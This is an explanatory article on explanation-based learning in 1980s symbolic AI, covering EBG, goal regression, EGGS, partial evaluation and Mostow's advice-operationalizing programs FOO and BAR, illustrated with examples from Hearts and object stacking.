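# Explanation-based learning in symbolic AI and its legacy

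## Learning from one example: the idea and its origins

Explanation-based learning (EBL) is a machine learning method in which a program forms a general rule from a single example. The program uses its existing knowledge of the subject to prove that the example belongs to the concept being learned, then keeps only the features of the example that the proof depends on. Researchers developed the method in the early 1980s within symbolic artificial intelligence, which represents knowledge as explicit statements and reasons from them.

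*Explanation-Based Learning* (Ellman, 1987), a survey of the early programs, illustrates the idea with a student who learns the card game Hearts by looking over a teacher's shoulder. Players must follow the suit of the first card if they can. The highest card of that suit takes the trick, and the winner scores a point for every heart in it. In the simplest version, players try to keep their scores low. Another player opens the trick with the eight of hearts. The teacher holds the queen, seven, four and two of hearts, and plays the seven.

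The student can work out why. The trick contains a heart, so whoever takes it collects points, and the teacher is better off losing it. High cards tend to win later tricks, so other things being equal it is better to get rid of a high card than a low one. The seven is the highest heart in the teacher's hand that is certain to lose to the eight. This reasoning doesn't depend on the score, the teacher's cards in other suits, or this being the fourth trick of the game. The student can drop those details and keep the rule that whenever a trick contains hearts, a player should play the highest legal card guaranteed to lose.

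Ellman then gives the student a different hand. In the sixth trick, the ten of spades and the queen of hearts are on the table, and the student holds the ace, eight and four of spades. The rule selects the eight of spades, which differs in both suit and rank from the card the teacher played.

### Similarity, bias and background knowledge

Most machine learning research at the time used another approach, which researchers called similarity-based learning. DeJong (1983), in *Untutored Concept Learning*, described it as the "standard theory of concept formation" in both psychology and AI. A teacher supplies examples, each a list of features, and says which belong to the concept. The program looks for the combination of features that the members share and the others lack. It needs no theory of the subject, but it needs several examples because any single example fits too many rules.

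In the Hearts example, the teacher's play already fits "play a seven", "play the card just below the one led" and "play your second-highest card of the suit led". Ellman's other hand rules out the first two but not the third, since the eight is also the second-highest spade in the student's hand. Showing that the third rule is wrong takes another hand, such as one with the queen, jack and seven of hearts, where the second-highest heart is the jack, which may well take the trick. A student who understands the game would not consider this rule, because being second-highest does not make a card lose.

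Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over another when both fit the data. Tom Mitchell of Rutgers University gave the term this meaning in 1980, and Ellman points out that a learner without bias could predict nothing beyond the examples it had seen. Programmers usually supplied the bias indirectly, for instance by limiting the vocabulary in which a program could describe concepts, or by allowing only definitions that join features with "and".

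In *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) warned that a program with an unsuitable description language may be unable to describe a concept, and therefore unable to learn it, however many examples it receives. A program that can describe a card only by its suit and rank, and can't compare it with the other cards in the trick, will never learn the Hearts rule. An expert on Hearts could not easily spot the flaw, because a restricted vocabulary does not look like a claim about the game. Ellman notes that the way to evaluate this kind of bias is to test it on examples.

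EBL puts the learner's preferences in a domain theory, the rules and facts the learner already has about its subject. The learner favors generalizations it can derive from that theory. Ellman calls this a declarative bias because it consists of statements that are true or false of the subject. An expert can read those statements and object to them before the program sees any examples. Programmers can also keep them in a separate module and change them without changing the learning procedure.

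In *Explanation-Based Generalization*, Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986) argue that similarity-based methods are inherently unable to justify their generalizations, and that explanation-based methods overcome this by relying on domain knowledge instead of bias. Domain knowledge does provide a justification, but only to the extent that the knowledge is correct, since a valid proof from a false premise can yield a false rule. Ellman is more careful and treats background knowledge as another type of bias.

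### Facts, rules and proofs

A domain theory typically contains facts and if-then rules. A fact says that a particular object has some property, or that it stands in some relation to another object. A rule uses variables, such as *x* and *y*, which can stand for any object. The following fragment of a theory about cups adapts one in DeJong and Mooney (1986), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, with simpler notation:

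```
Facts    light(object1)
         red(object1)
         has-part(object1, handle1)
         handle(handle1)

Rule 1   if light(x) and has-part(x, y) and handle(y)
         then liftable(x)

Rule 2   if open-vessel(x) and stable(x) and liftable(x)
         then cup(x)
```

To prove that object1 is liftable, a program substitutes object1 for *x* and handle1 for *y* throughout Rule 1. Each of the three conditions now matches a fact, so the conclusion follows. To prove that object1 is a cup, the program applies Rule 2 to object1. It has already proved "liftable" but must still prove "open-vessel" and "stable" from further facts and rules. The finished proof is a tree, with the target concept (the concept to be learned, here "cup") at the top, the rules in the middle and the observed facts at the bottom.

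In the EBL literature, an explanation is a proof of this kind, which is narrower than the everyday sense of the word. The proof shows which features of the example matter. The color of object1 appears nowhere in the tree, so the same proof works for a red cup or a blue one. The identity of object1 does not matter either, since any light object with a handle would satisfy Rule 1. Explanation-based generalization (EBG), which Mitchell and colleagues published in 1986, uses these observations to extract a rule from a proof systematically.

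The fragment also shows how people can criticize a domain theory. It goes back to a program by Patrick Winston and colleagues, which inferred that a handle makes a cup liftable because a handle makes a suitcase liftable. DeJong and Mooney object that the same reasoning would accept a cup with a suitcase handle, something like a small pail, which would be hard to hold and drink from at the same time. They found this fault without training data, by reading the rule and thinking about cups.

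### Why researchers wanted it

Earlier attempts at machine learning had often started with almost no knowledge, and the results were disappointing. In *Using Meta-level Inference to Constrain Search and to Learn Strategies*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, Silver (1984) argues that people tried to build general-purpose learning programs before they had built enough problem-solving programs to know what was worth learning. Silver quotes John McCarthy, a founder of AI, who wrote in 1959 that before a program can learn something "it must first be capable of being told it". Many researchers put learning aside as a result. DeJong (1981), in *Generalizations Based on Explanations*, reaches a similar conclusion about systems that started with little or no knowledge.

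By the early 1980s, AI had programs that could use knowledge people gave them, but supplying that knowledge had become the hard part. DeJong's earlier program FRUMP skimmed stories by matching them to schemas, general patterns of events with slots for the particular people and objects. In *Automatic Schema Acquisition in a Natural Language Environment*, DeJong (1982) calls FRUMP very successful but says its main weakness was its limited stock of schemas, because a person had to write each one by hand. The problem was worse for builders of expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to tasks such as diagnosis or circuit design. They had to get specialists to put their methods into words, a step that DeJong and Mooney describe as a bottleneck. A program that could learn from each case it met would ease both problems.

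Interest grew fast. In *A Summary of Machine Learning Papers From IJCAI-85*, Dietterich, Flann and Wilkins reviewed 31 learning papers from the main international AI conference of August 1985, more than at any earlier meeting. Explanation-based methods were among the areas that drew the most attention, as were learning apprentices, which are systems that learn by watching an expert solve problems.

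The other attraction was that people seem to learn this way. DeJong tells of cutting a plywood panel to cover a broken window. The sheet had a smooth side and a rough side, and DeJong sawed it with the smooth side down, which tore splinters out of that side. A handsaw cuts on the downward stroke and pulls wood away from the unsupported lower surface, so the smooth side should have faced up.

But DeJong learned more from one spoiled panel than "smooth side up". Knowing the cause, DeJong could also predict that the problem would arise when the wood splinters easily, one face needs protecting, and the cut runs across the grain. DeJong's electric saber saw cuts on the upward stroke, so with that tool the smooth side should face down. Looking for common features in this one accident would not have produced the opposite advice for a different saw.

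The early papers relied a good deal on anecdotes like this. Ellman remarked in May 1987 that the EBL literature cited no experimental evidence that people can learn from single examples, and offered only a logic circuits textbook that works through a three-bit shift register and then asks the student to design a four-bit one. The exercise shows that textbook writers expect students to learn this way, but not that students do. In July 1987, *Schema Acquisition from One Example* (Ahn, Mooney and colleagues) presented experiments on the question.

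### From STRIPS to the papers of 1986

In 1972, before the field of explanation-based learning (EBL) existed, Richard Fikes, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson described how STRIPS, a planning program for a robot, could generalize a finished plan and store it for reuse. DeJong and Mooney trace the roots of EBL to STRIPS but credit its revival to DeJong, Mitchell and Bernard Silver, who worked independently of one another.

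DeJong, at the University of Illinois, worked on learning from stories. The program ESA ("explanatory schema acquisition") was meant to achieve what DeJong called "insight learning", in which a system learns the principle behind a single input. DeJong illustrates the approach with a bank teller who discovers that the boss has embezzled $100,000 and demands $15,000 to keep quiet. From this one story, the method forms a general schema for blackmail. The schema replaces the $15,000 with any sum that the victim can raise and would rather pay than face exposure. It leaves out the fact that the victim was the teller's boss, because no step in the explanation uses it.

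At Rutgers, Mitchell and Paul Utgoff built LEX2, a program that learned when a given step is worth trying in solving an integral. An earlier version, LEX, had learned the same kind of thing by comparing many examples, so the two programs applied the rival approaches to the same domain.

Silver's program LP learned to solve equations of the kind set in British A-level examinations, taken at the end of secondary school. *Learning Equation Solving Methods from Examples* (Silver, 1983) explains how LP compared successive lines of a worked solution to discover new algebraic rules. LP also worked out the strategic purpose of each step, which was usually to make a later step possible. It stored the result as a plan and followed it flexibly when solving new equations.

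Integration and school algebra suit the method well, since a person can write down most of the relevant rules. Stories are harder. DeJong's approach to them required a large body of general knowledge about what people want and how they try to get it.

Other researchers came to similar methods through analogy. Winston's group, which produced the cup theory, wanted vision systems to recognize objects without anyone having to describe what every object looks like. Since it is easier to describe what a cup is for than what it looks like, their program started with a functional description. It learned a physical description by using familiar objects as precedents to explain how a particular cup met the functional one. Jaime Carbonell had programs reuse the derivation of an old solution as a guide to a new problem.

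Two papers in the first volume of the journal *Machine Learning* brought this work together in 1986. Mitchell and colleagues proposed EBG as a single procedure that could reproduce the results of several earlier systems. They also settled some of the vocabulary, replacing Mitchell's term "goal-directed generalization" with "explanation-based generalization", which they credit to DeJong, and taking "similarity-based" from Michael Lebowitz.

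DeJong and Mooney replied in the same volume. They preferred the term "learning" to "generalization" because a program can also use an explanation to narrow a rule that has turned out too broad, as with the pail-like cup. They also complained that EBG did not specify where the explanation comes from. A program that finds its own proof needs far more search power than one that watches someone else solve the problem and only has to make sense of the steps.

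### Four descriptions of one method

Builders of these programs described them in such different terms that it was easy to miss how similar the programs were. Ellman sorted the descriptions under four headings, all of which fit the Hearts student: justified generalization, chunking, operationalization and justified analogy.

In the *justified generalization* view, the student derives a rule that follows logically from one play and prior knowledge of the game. Mitchell and DeJong usually described their work this way, and it remained the most common view.

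*Chunking* means combining a series of steps into one step with the same effect. Once the student has reasoned from the points to the high cards to the seven, they can store the result and next time go straight from the cards on the table to the play. STRIPS did this with robot plans, and the later problem-solving system Soar also used chunking.

*Operationalization* turns an instruction or a concept into terms that the learner can directly observe, compute or carry out. For example, "avoid taking points", which is sound advice that a beginner cannot act on, might become "play the highest legal card guaranteed to lose". Jack Mostow wrote programs that made translations of this kind.

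*Justified analogy* applies a conclusion from one case to another when background knowledge guarantees that it holds there too. A student who faces the ten of spades can recall the teacher's seven of hearts and check that the same reasoning applies, without having stored any rule.

Ellman considers the differences between the headings largely a matter of interpretation, and shows that one program can often fit under all four. The choice of heading still affects how people judge a program. People who think of EBL as generalization will ask whether the learned rule is correct, while those who think of it as chunking will ask whether storing the rule saved time.

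## How a proof becomes a general rule

Explanation-based generalization (EBG) turns a proof about one example into a rule that can cover many others. Mitchell and colleagues demonstrate it on the problem of deciding when one object can safely stand on another. The procedure takes four inputs:

- The *target concept* comes with a definition. In this problem, it is safe to stack *x* on *y* if *y* is not fragile or if *x* is lighter than *y*.
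- The *training example* describes one case that fits the definition. Here, a red box with a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1 rests on a blue end table.
- The *domain theory* includes rules for working out an object's weight.
- The *operationality criterion* specifies which terms the learned rule may use. This one allows the terms that describe the example, such as volume and color, and a few that are easy to check, such as whether one number is less than another.

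The definition of the target concept is already correct, so without the operationality criterion a program could return it unchanged and learn nothing. But a program that observes only features such as volume and color can't directly tell which of two objects is lighter. EBG restates the definition in terms the program can use.

The resulting rule gives a sufficient condition for the target concept, though not always a necessary one. If the theory is right, every pair of objects that meets the condition is safe to stack, but some safe pairs may not meet it.

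### Proving that the box is safe

In simplified notation, the proof needs four rules. Each has its own variables, which makes the substitutions easier to follow later.

```
Stacking rule      if lighter(p, q)
                   then safe-to-stack(p, q)

Comparison rule    if weight(r, w1) and weight(s, w2) and less(w1, w2)
                   then lighter(r, s)

Weight rule        if volume(t, v) and density(t, d)
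                   then weight(t, v × d)

End-table rule     if end-table(u)
                   then weight(u, 5)
```

The stacking rule is the part of the target concept's definition that this example satisfies. The end-table rule supplies a default weight, which the program uses when it has no more specific information about a particular table.

EBG first proves that the box is safe on the table. In the tree below, each line follows from the lines indented beneath it.

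```
safe-to-stack(box1, table1)
    lighter(box1, table1)
        weight(box1, 0.1)
            volume(box1, 1)
            density(box1, 0.1)
        weight(table1, 5)
            end-table(table1)
        less(0.1, 5)
```

The weight rule multiplies the box's volume by its density and gives a weight of 0.1. The end-table rule gives the table a weight of 5. Since 0.1 is less than 5, the box is lighter than the table under the comparison rule, and therefore safe to stack on it under the stacking rule.

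EBG drops the colors of the two objects and the names of their owners because they do not appear in the tree. It also drops the facts that the upper object is a box and that it is already on the table.

### Working back through the proof

At this stage the proof shows that the box's volume and density matter, but not which other volumes and densities would also work. The program finds these by goal regression, working backwards through the proof to find the conditions under which each step still holds. Goal regression is unrelated to statistical regression.

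The program starts from the target concept in its general form, safe-to-stack(*x*, *y*). It matches this expression with the conclusion of the rule that the proof used, and records the substitutions that make the two identical. It then makes the same substitutions in the rule's conditions and replaces the original expression with those conditions. It repeats these steps until every remaining condition is operational.

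| Expression | Rule | Substitutions | What replaces the expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe-to-stack(x, y) | Stacking | x for p, y for q | lighter(x, y) |
| lighter(x, y) | Comparison | x for r, y for s | weight(x, w1), weight(y, w2), less(w1, w2) |
| weight(x, w1) | Weight | x for t, v × d for w1 | volume(x, v), density(x, d) |
| weight(y, w2) | End-table | y for u, 5 for w2 | end-table(y) |
| less(w1, w2) | None | v × d for w1, 5 for w2 | less(v × d, 5) |

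No rule in the theory concludes that one number is less than another, so the program keeps that condition and fills in the values it has found for *w1* and *w2*. The remaining conditions make up the learned rule:

```
if volume(x, v) and density(x, d) and less(v × d, 5) and end-table(y)
then safe-to-stack(x, y)
```

In words, it is safe to put *x* on *y* if *y* is an end table and *x*'s volume times its density is less than 5.

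Suppose the program is given two new boxes, each with a volume of 8. One has a density of 0.5, so the product is 4 and the rule allows putting it on an end table. The other has a density of 0.75, so the product is 6 and the rule does not apply. Both boxes are much larger and denser than the one in the training example, but the program can tell them apart without further examples.

A similarity-based learner would have trouble finding this rule. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such learners usually prefer simple features, so they would have to consider a vast number of irrelevant ones, perhaps including whether the two objects' owners are of different sexes, before they tried multiplying two measurements and comparing the product with 5. EBG gets the multiplication directly from the weight rule.

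### Why replacing constants with variables is not enough

Replacing every constant in a proof with a variable seems to be an easier way to generalize it. This works for the cup example, and some early explanation-based programs, including Mitchell's, were built on the assumption that it always would.

It fails for the box. The conditions at the bottom of the proof mention the numbers 1, 0.1 and 5. If the program replaces them with *a*, *b* and *c*, it gets this rule:

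```
if volume(x, a) and density(x, b) and less(b, c) and end-table(y)
then safe-to-stack(x, y)
```

Because the box has a volume of 1, its density and its weight are both 0.1, and the shortcut gives them the same variable. The new rule therefore compares *c* with the object's density instead of its weight. Nothing connects *c* to the weight of the table either, so any number larger than the density satisfies the rule. The rule would allow a cast-iron stove on an end table. Keeping the original numbers would be no better, because the rule would then cover only objects with a volume of exactly 1 and a density of exactly 0.1.

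Goal regression avoids both errors because it follows the rules in the proof. The weight rule works for any volume and density, so those can vary, but the program must multiply them. The end-table rule works only for a weight of 5, so that number stays fixed.

Replacing constants with variables can also make a plan too general. *A Domain Independent Explanation-Based Generalizer* (Mooney and Bennett, 1986) repeats an example from the original work on STRIPS, the robot planner of 1972. In this plan, the robot goes from Room 1 to Room 2 and then performs a special push, which can only move a box from Room 2 to Room 1. If the rooms are replaced with variables, the robot could go to any room before attempting the special push.

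In the other plan, the robot goes from Room 1 to Room 2 and uses an ordinary push to move a box into Room 1. The shortcut uses the same variable for both mentions of Room 1, so the general plan works only if the robot pushes the box back to the room where the robot started, even though the actions don't require this. A correct generalization lets the robot push the box into any room that connects to Room 2.

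### Why the rule misses some safe cases

The learned rule covers only cases that share the structure of the original proof. For example, if the end table is not fragile, the box that weighs 6 is safe under the definition of the target concept, but the learned rule does not cover it because the proof relied on the box being lighter than the table.

DeJong and Mooney give the example of an ashtray whose density the program does not know. If the theory includes a rule that ashtrays weigh 1 by default, the program can prove that the ashtray is lighter than the table. It can't prove this with the learned rule, because that rule requires a volume and a density.

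EBG also uses a reduced form of goal regression. The full version finds the weakest conditions under which a rule leads to a given conclusion, so it has to consider every way of matching the rule and the conclusion. EBG considers only the match used in the example. When a rule has alternative conditions, EBG follows only the one that the example satisfied.

These restrictions keep the procedure simple, but Etzioni and Minton (1992) argue in *Why EBL Produces Overly-Specific Knowledge* that even the weakest condition for one particular proof may be narrower than necessary, since another proof might reach the same conclusion from weaker conditions. They report that in practice EBL frequently retains irrelevant features of its training examples.

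A program that keeps its original theory can still handle cases the rule misses by proving them from the beginning.

### DeJong and Mooney's objections

Narrow rules were a serious problem for DeJong and Mooney, who worked on stories and robot assembly. They describe a program that learns about kidnapping from a story in which the kidnapper telephones the victim's father to demand a ransom. The call belongs in the explanation because the father would not pay without knowing the terms. EBG would therefore keep the call, and the resulting rule would cover only kidnappers who use the telephone, even though a ransom note would serve the same purpose.

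Their remedy relies on schemas that the program already has. A telephone call is one way of communicating, so the program can drop the call and keep the more general act of communication. The kidnapper in the story points a gun at the victim to get her into his car. Because the program already has a schema for capturing someone, it can remove the gun and the car before it generalizes, and work out a suitable method of capture when it next needs one. It keeps the connections between the schemas, such as the requirement that the person who pays values the captive's freedom.

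The program must fill in the missing details each time it uses the wider rule, so removing a detail makes sense only if the program can easily supply another. DeJong and Mooney therefore wanted operationality to depend on the schemas a program had at the time, whereas Mitchell and colleagues treated it as an input.

They also wanted the procedure to consider where an explanation came from. Suppose a program knows a lot of physics and has to find a way to turn electricity into light. Without help, it faces a search much like Edison's, and it might arrive at the neon light instead of the light bulb. The hint "try tungsten", or a description of a working bulb, makes the search far easier. Watching an expert provides the same kind of hints.

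The drawback is that the expert may do the task badly. In DeJong and Mooney's example, a demonstrator shows a robot arm how to build a miniature bench by fitting pegs on one piece into holes in another. The demonstrator lifts the first piece straight up, moves it across in a straight line, rotates it, and lowers it into place. Straight-line movements are slow because the robot must calculate many intermediate positions. It would be quicker to bring the piece to the right position and angle in a single free movement, and then lower it.

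All the demonstrated movements contribute to building the bench, so they all appear in the proof, and EBG would preserve the inefficient method. DeJong and Mooney's procedure checks each part of an observed solution against the program's existing schemas and substitutes a more efficient schema if there is one. It can improve on the expert's method only where the program already has a better one.

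Their remaining complaint, a technical one, was that goal regression generalizes a rule's conditions but not its conclusion, which can produce a false rule. Their example is a theory in which a person who hates someone and has a weapon will kill them, and a person who is depressed hates themselves. From the facts that John is depressed and has bought a gun, the program proves that John will kill himself. Goal regression starts from kill(*x*, *y*) and ends with the conditions that *y* is depressed and has bought a gun. These conditions don't mention *x*, so the rule would imply that anyone will kill *y*.

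The proof is valid only when killer and victim are the same person, so the conclusion should be kill(*y*, *y*). A program using EBG can discover this only by running the proof forwards again from the generalized conditions. DeJong and Mooney acknowledge that Mitchell and others had described this extra step elsewhere, but the 1986 account of EBG omits it.

### Generalizing the whole proof at once

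The Illinois group had developed its own way of generalizing proofs, which does not need the second pass. Mooney and Bennett named it EGGS, for "Explanation Generalization using Global Substitution". It works as follows:

1. Start with an empty list of substitutions.
2. Choose a place in the proof where the conclusion of one rule supplies a condition of another. Apply the current list to both expressions, find the most general substitution that makes them identical, and add it to the list.
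3. Do the same for every other such place, in any order.
4. Apply the finished list to every expression in the proof.

The list leaves out matches between a rule and a fact about the example, which removes the particular objects. That leaves three matches in the stacking proof. Matching the comparison rule to the stacking rule replaces *r* and *s* with *p* and *q*. Matching the weight rule replaces *t* with *p* and *w1* with *v* × *d*. Matching the end-table rule replaces *u* with *q* and *w2* with 5. The program applies these substitutions throughout the proof and gets the same rule as EBG, with *p* and *q* instead of *x* and *y*.

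EGGS generalizes the conclusion and all the intermediate steps along with the conditions. In the proof about John, it would make the killer and the victim the same person without further work. It can also build the list while constructing the proof, whereas EBG traces back through a finished proof.

Mooney and Bennett compared how much work the methods require. EGGS makes one match for each connection in the proof, and EBG makes two because it passes through the proof in both directions. The stacking proof has three connections and 11 expressions. By their formulas, EGGS would need three matches and 14 substitutions, and EBG would need six matches and at least 22 substitutions. The method in STRIPS resembles EGGS but applies each substitution to the whole proof immediately, so it would need three matches and 33 substitutions. Mooney and Bennett caution that these counts give only a rough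 idea of the computation required, since some expressions take longer to match than others.

EGGS was tested on problems including stories, robot plans, integrals and logical theorems. In one example, a designer builds a circuit that computes "(*a* or *b*) and (*c* or *d*)" from three NOR gates, each of which outputs true only when both its inputs are false. EGGS finds that the proof of correctness does not depend on what is inside the two pairs of parentheses, so the general design can combine any two expressions with "and". Just replacing *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* with variables would have kept the two "or"s and made the design too specific.

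A separate list of substitutions also makes it easier to undo part of a generalization. If the program can look up the weights of objects directly, it can cancel the match between the comparison rule and the weight rule, and the substitutions that came from it. The stacking rule then requires only that *x* weigh less than 5 and that *y* be an end table, so it covers the ashtray. DeJong and Mooney considered this ability an important advantage over goal regression.

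### EBG as partial evaluation

In 1988 Frank van Harmelen and Alan Bundy argued that EBG was essentially the same as partial evaluation, a technique for making a general program faster by specializing it to fixed inputs. For example, a program might raise any number *n* to any power. If a user needs only cubes, a partial evaluator can carry out in advance the steps that depend on the power and produce a shorter program that computes *n* × *n* × *n*.

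A domain theory also works as a program in a language such as Prolog, which runs programs by searching for proofs. A partial evaluator specializes such a program by replacing each condition with the conditions of a rule that can establish it, until only operational conditions remain. EBG makes the same replacements when it works back through a proof.

EBG follows one proof, whereas partial evaluation can follow all of them. Mozetič and Holzbaur (1991) explain in *Extending Explanation-Based Generalization by Abstraction Operators* that, on van Harmelen and Bundy's account, the example only restricts the search for a proof. If a programmer leaves out the example, the result is equivalent to the original definition.

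The stacking theory shows what this means. Assume that the program can observe directly whether an object is fragile. Partial evaluation without an example then produces four rules, under which it is safe to put *x* on *y* if any of the following holds:

- *y* is not fragile.
- *y* is an end table, and *x*'s volume times its density is less than 5.
- *x*'s volume times its density is less than *y*'s volume times its density.
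- *x* is an end table, and *y*'s volume times its density is more than 5.

The theory also allows the program to compare one end table with another, but that comparison fails because 5 is not less than 5. From the box example, EBG produces only the rule about putting light objects on end tables.

Mozetič and Holzbaur applied partial evaluation, without an example, to a model of an inverter, a circuit that turns low voltage into high and high into low. Their model contained two resistors and a transistor that was either off or fully on. Partial evaluation produced two rules, one for each state of the transistor, that referred only to simple arithmetic on voltages and currents. Given an example with an input of 0.5 volts, EBG would have produced only the rule for the "off" state, because the transistor is off when the input is below 0.7 volts.

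### What the example contributes

If a program can do without the example, why give it one? In *Explanation Based Program Transformation*, Bruynooghe, De Raedt and De Schreye (1989) acknowledge that EBL is similar to partial evaluation but reply that the point of EBL is to use the example to control the process.

Control matters because the number of possible proofs grows quickly. The stacking theory has only a few, but if a proof depends on ten conditions and the theory has three ways of establishing each, there are 59,049 combinations. A theory with recursive rules may have infinitely many. An example gives the program one proof that has been useful at least once.

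Bruynooghe and colleagues took the idea further by using the example to guide how they restructured a program. Their method looks for repeated work in the program's solution to one problem. For instance, a simple program for computing the fifth Fibonacci number computes the third one twice. The method uses this pattern to write a general program that computes any Fibonacci number without the repetition.

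The disadvantage of following a single proof is that the learned rule does not cover everything the original definition covers, so the program has to keep both. Bruynooghe and colleagues note that traditional EBL systems add rules and never remove old ones. A new rule may quickly lead to a first solution, but it also adds to the possibilities the program may have to search.

In *Lazy Partial Evaluation* (1992), Clark and Holte proposed a compromise between EBG and full partial evaluation. Their method starts from examples, as EBG does, but it also generalizes and stores the work from failed proofs. Together, the stored proofs are equivalent to the original definition, so they can replace it. This took much less computation than EBG and avoided the vast amount of memory that full partial evaluation can require.

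The strongest evidence against using examples comes from Etzioni's program STATIC, which learned advice for a general problem solver called PRODIGY by analyzing only the definition of each type of problem. In *STATIC* (1991), Etzioni compared the program with PRODIGY's own explanation-based learner, which learned from training problems. STATIC acquired its advice 26 to 77 times faster, and that advice sped up PRODIGY up to three times as much.

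But a program that ignores examples has no information about which problems it will meet most often. If people in a house often put things on end tables, a rule about doing so is useful, but a rule about putting an end table on top of something else may never be. In *DYNAMIC* (1992), Pérez and Etzioni propose a middle course, in which training problems show where a program has something to learn but do not determine the explanations it builds.

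## Turning advice into actions a program can carry out

"Don't lead a suit in which some opponent has no cards left" is good advice in Hearts. An opponent who can't follow suit may play any card, and so can give a heart to whoever wins the trick. But players can't see one another's hands, so they can't follow the advice directly. Mostow (1983) uses this example in *A Problem-Solver for Making Advice Operational* to show why a program must operationalize some advice, or turn it into actions it can carry out, before following it.

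EBG took its operationality criterion from this work, but it starts from an example and a proof. Mostow's programs had only the advice and some definitions, so they had to rewrite the advice until it was usable.

### McCarthy's advice taker

John McCarthy proposed a program called the advice taker at a symposium in England in November 1958. In *Programs with Common Sense*, he observes that people instruct computers with lists of commands, but instruct each other mainly by describing a situation and saying what they want. Commands run quickly and assume no earlier knowledge, but descriptions let the listener use what it already knows. The order of descriptions also matters less, so the instructor can add an afterthought. The advice taker would accept descriptions, deduce their consequences, and act whenever it deduced a command.

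In McCarthy's example, someone sitting at a desk at home wants to get to the airport. The program is given the facts that the car is at home, that home and the airport are in the same county, and that one can walk around the home and drive around the county. It also has general rules for joining two actions into a plan and for starting any plan that leads to something wanted. From want(at(I, airport)) it deduces the first step of the trip, do(go(desk, car, walking)).

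McCarthy chose the 16 premises by hand and admitted that he could not fully explain how the program would pick them out of everything it knew. In the discussion afterwards, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said that the paper belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas", which a colleague had recently proposed.

The airport problem is also easier than Hearts in one respect, because the traveler knows where the car is and can walk to it. The Hearts player does not know the facts the advice refers to and cannot directly control who takes the trick.

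In *Operationalizing Heuristics*, Mostow and Hayes-Roth (1979) planned a system that would translate such advice from English into a formal language, make it operational, combine it with other advice, and apply the result to the task. Mostow's program FOO ("First Operational Operationalizer"), the subject of a 1981 doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, dealt with the second step, making the advice operational.

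### How FOO rewrites "avoid taking points"

A person first had to put the advice into FOO's formal language. In notation like that of the earlier proofs, "avoid taking points during the current trick" is:

```
avoid(take-points(me), trick)
```

FOO had definitions of the terms, including these two:

```
avoid(event, period)   means   achieve(not(during(period, event)))

trick                  means   each player plays a card, and then
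                               the winner takes the trick
```

It also had transformation rules, which say how to rewrite an expression and do not depend on the subject. *Example Learning System*, a set of lecture notes from Cardiff University, gives the main stages of the rewriting:

1. *Unfolding* replaces a term with its definition. After FOO unfolds "avoid" and "trick", the advice is to ensure that I do not take points while the players play their cards and the winner takes the trick.
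2. *Case analysis* considers the two parts of the trick separately. Nobody takes points by playing a card, so FOO drops that part. It then unfolds "take points". The advice is now to ensure that, while the winner is taking the cards played, I am not taking a card that carries points.
3. *Partial matching* compares two expressions and works out what would make them the same. "The winner takes card *c1*" and "I take card *c2*" describe the same event if I am the winner and *c1* is *c2*.

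This produces a much simpler expression:

```
achieve(not(have-points(cards-played) and trick-winner = me))
```

In other words, the player should not win a trick that has points in it. The player still can't carry this out, because the outcome may depend on cards that others have yet to play. FOO's definitions can't supply the missing information, so the program has to approximate.

One of its rules replaces a condition with the claim that the condition is possible, which counts as true unless the player knows that it is false. "The trick has points" therefore becomes "the trick could have points". FOO also replaces losing the trick with playing a low card, which makes losing more likely. The final version is:

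```
achieve(if in-suit-led(card-of(me)) and possible(trick-has-points)
        then low(card-of(me)))
```

Under this rule, the player plays a low card when following suit in a trick that might contain points. The player can check the conditions and perform the action.

Ellman points out that the advice became less general and less accurate when FOO made it executable. The original advice covers every trick, but the new version applies only when the player is following suit. It can also fail. If someone leads the two of hearts and a player follows with the three, that play obeys the rule but still takes the trick if nobody plays a higher heart. The student in the earlier Hearts example, who explained why the teacher played the seven, ended up with a better rule: play the highest legal card guaranteed to lose. FOO's version doesn't favor the seven over the two, because FOO was not given the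 information that low cards are worth saving.

### How much a person had to do

FOO could apply its rules but could not choose among them. A person planned each derivation and chose the rule for each step, and some derivations took more than 100 steps. The program made sure that each step followed an explicit rule.

Mostow's next program, BAR, automated part of the planning. It uses means-ends analysis, which compares the current expression with the kind of expression wanted and looks for a rule that reduces the difference. BAR must therefore identify which parts of an expression cause that difference, so Mostow labeled each term as operational if a player can use it and non-operational otherwise. "Point cards" is operational because a player always knows which cards are worth points, but "void", which describes a player with no cards left in a suit, is not.

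BAR works out the status of longer expressions from general rules. Under one rule, a player can achieve a condition if they can check it and control the thing it applies to. A player can see whether a card in their hand is low and chooses which card to play, so "play a low card" is achievable. The player can't achieve "make my opponent play a low card" because the opponent chooses that card.

Earlier programs that used means-ends analysis often relied on a hand-written table of which rule removes which difference. BAR determines this by analyzing the rules, so a programmer can add a rule without changing the rest of the program. Mostow reports that BAR cut the number of alternatives by a factor of about 1,000 compared with an earlier operationalizer. A person still had to choose among the remaining plans.

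Different sequences of rules can turn the same advice into very different procedures. Mostow's thesis contains at least two versions of "avoid taking points". One plays a low card, and another searches for cards certain to avoid points in the current trick.

The thesis also addresses the problem of the opponents' hidden cards. In *Learning to Use Operational Advice*, Fürnkranz, Pfahringer and colleagues describe two kinds of evidence that the thesis uses to detect a void. If every card of a suit is either in the player's own hand or already out, the opponents have none. If an opponent failed to follow a suit in an earlier trick, that opponent has none left. Both tests rely on information the player has. They will miss an opponent who has just followed suit with their last diamond, because there is no evidence of the void yet.

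### What counts as operational

Mostow called a procedure operational if a particular agent could use it to carry out a particular task. Mitchell and colleagues based the operationality criterion of EBG on this definition, but in their stacking example the criterion is a fixed list of permitted terms.

DeJong and Mooney objected that nobody had explained how to draw up such a list, or how easy a term must be to check before it qualifies. They also argued that no list of terms could be enough, because difficulty depends on what a term applies to. A program can easily establish that "2 + 2 = 4" is provable, but in 1986 nobody knew whether Fermat's last theorem was. Similarly, volume is easy to calculate for a box but hard for an irregular lump of rock. A list limited to terms that are easy in every case would exclude volume, and EBG could not learn its stacking rule.

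Their alternative was to base the criterion on the schemas the program already has, which let them drop the telephone from the kidnapping rule. The criterion then changes as the program learns, because each new schema makes another goal operational and available for use in later explanations.

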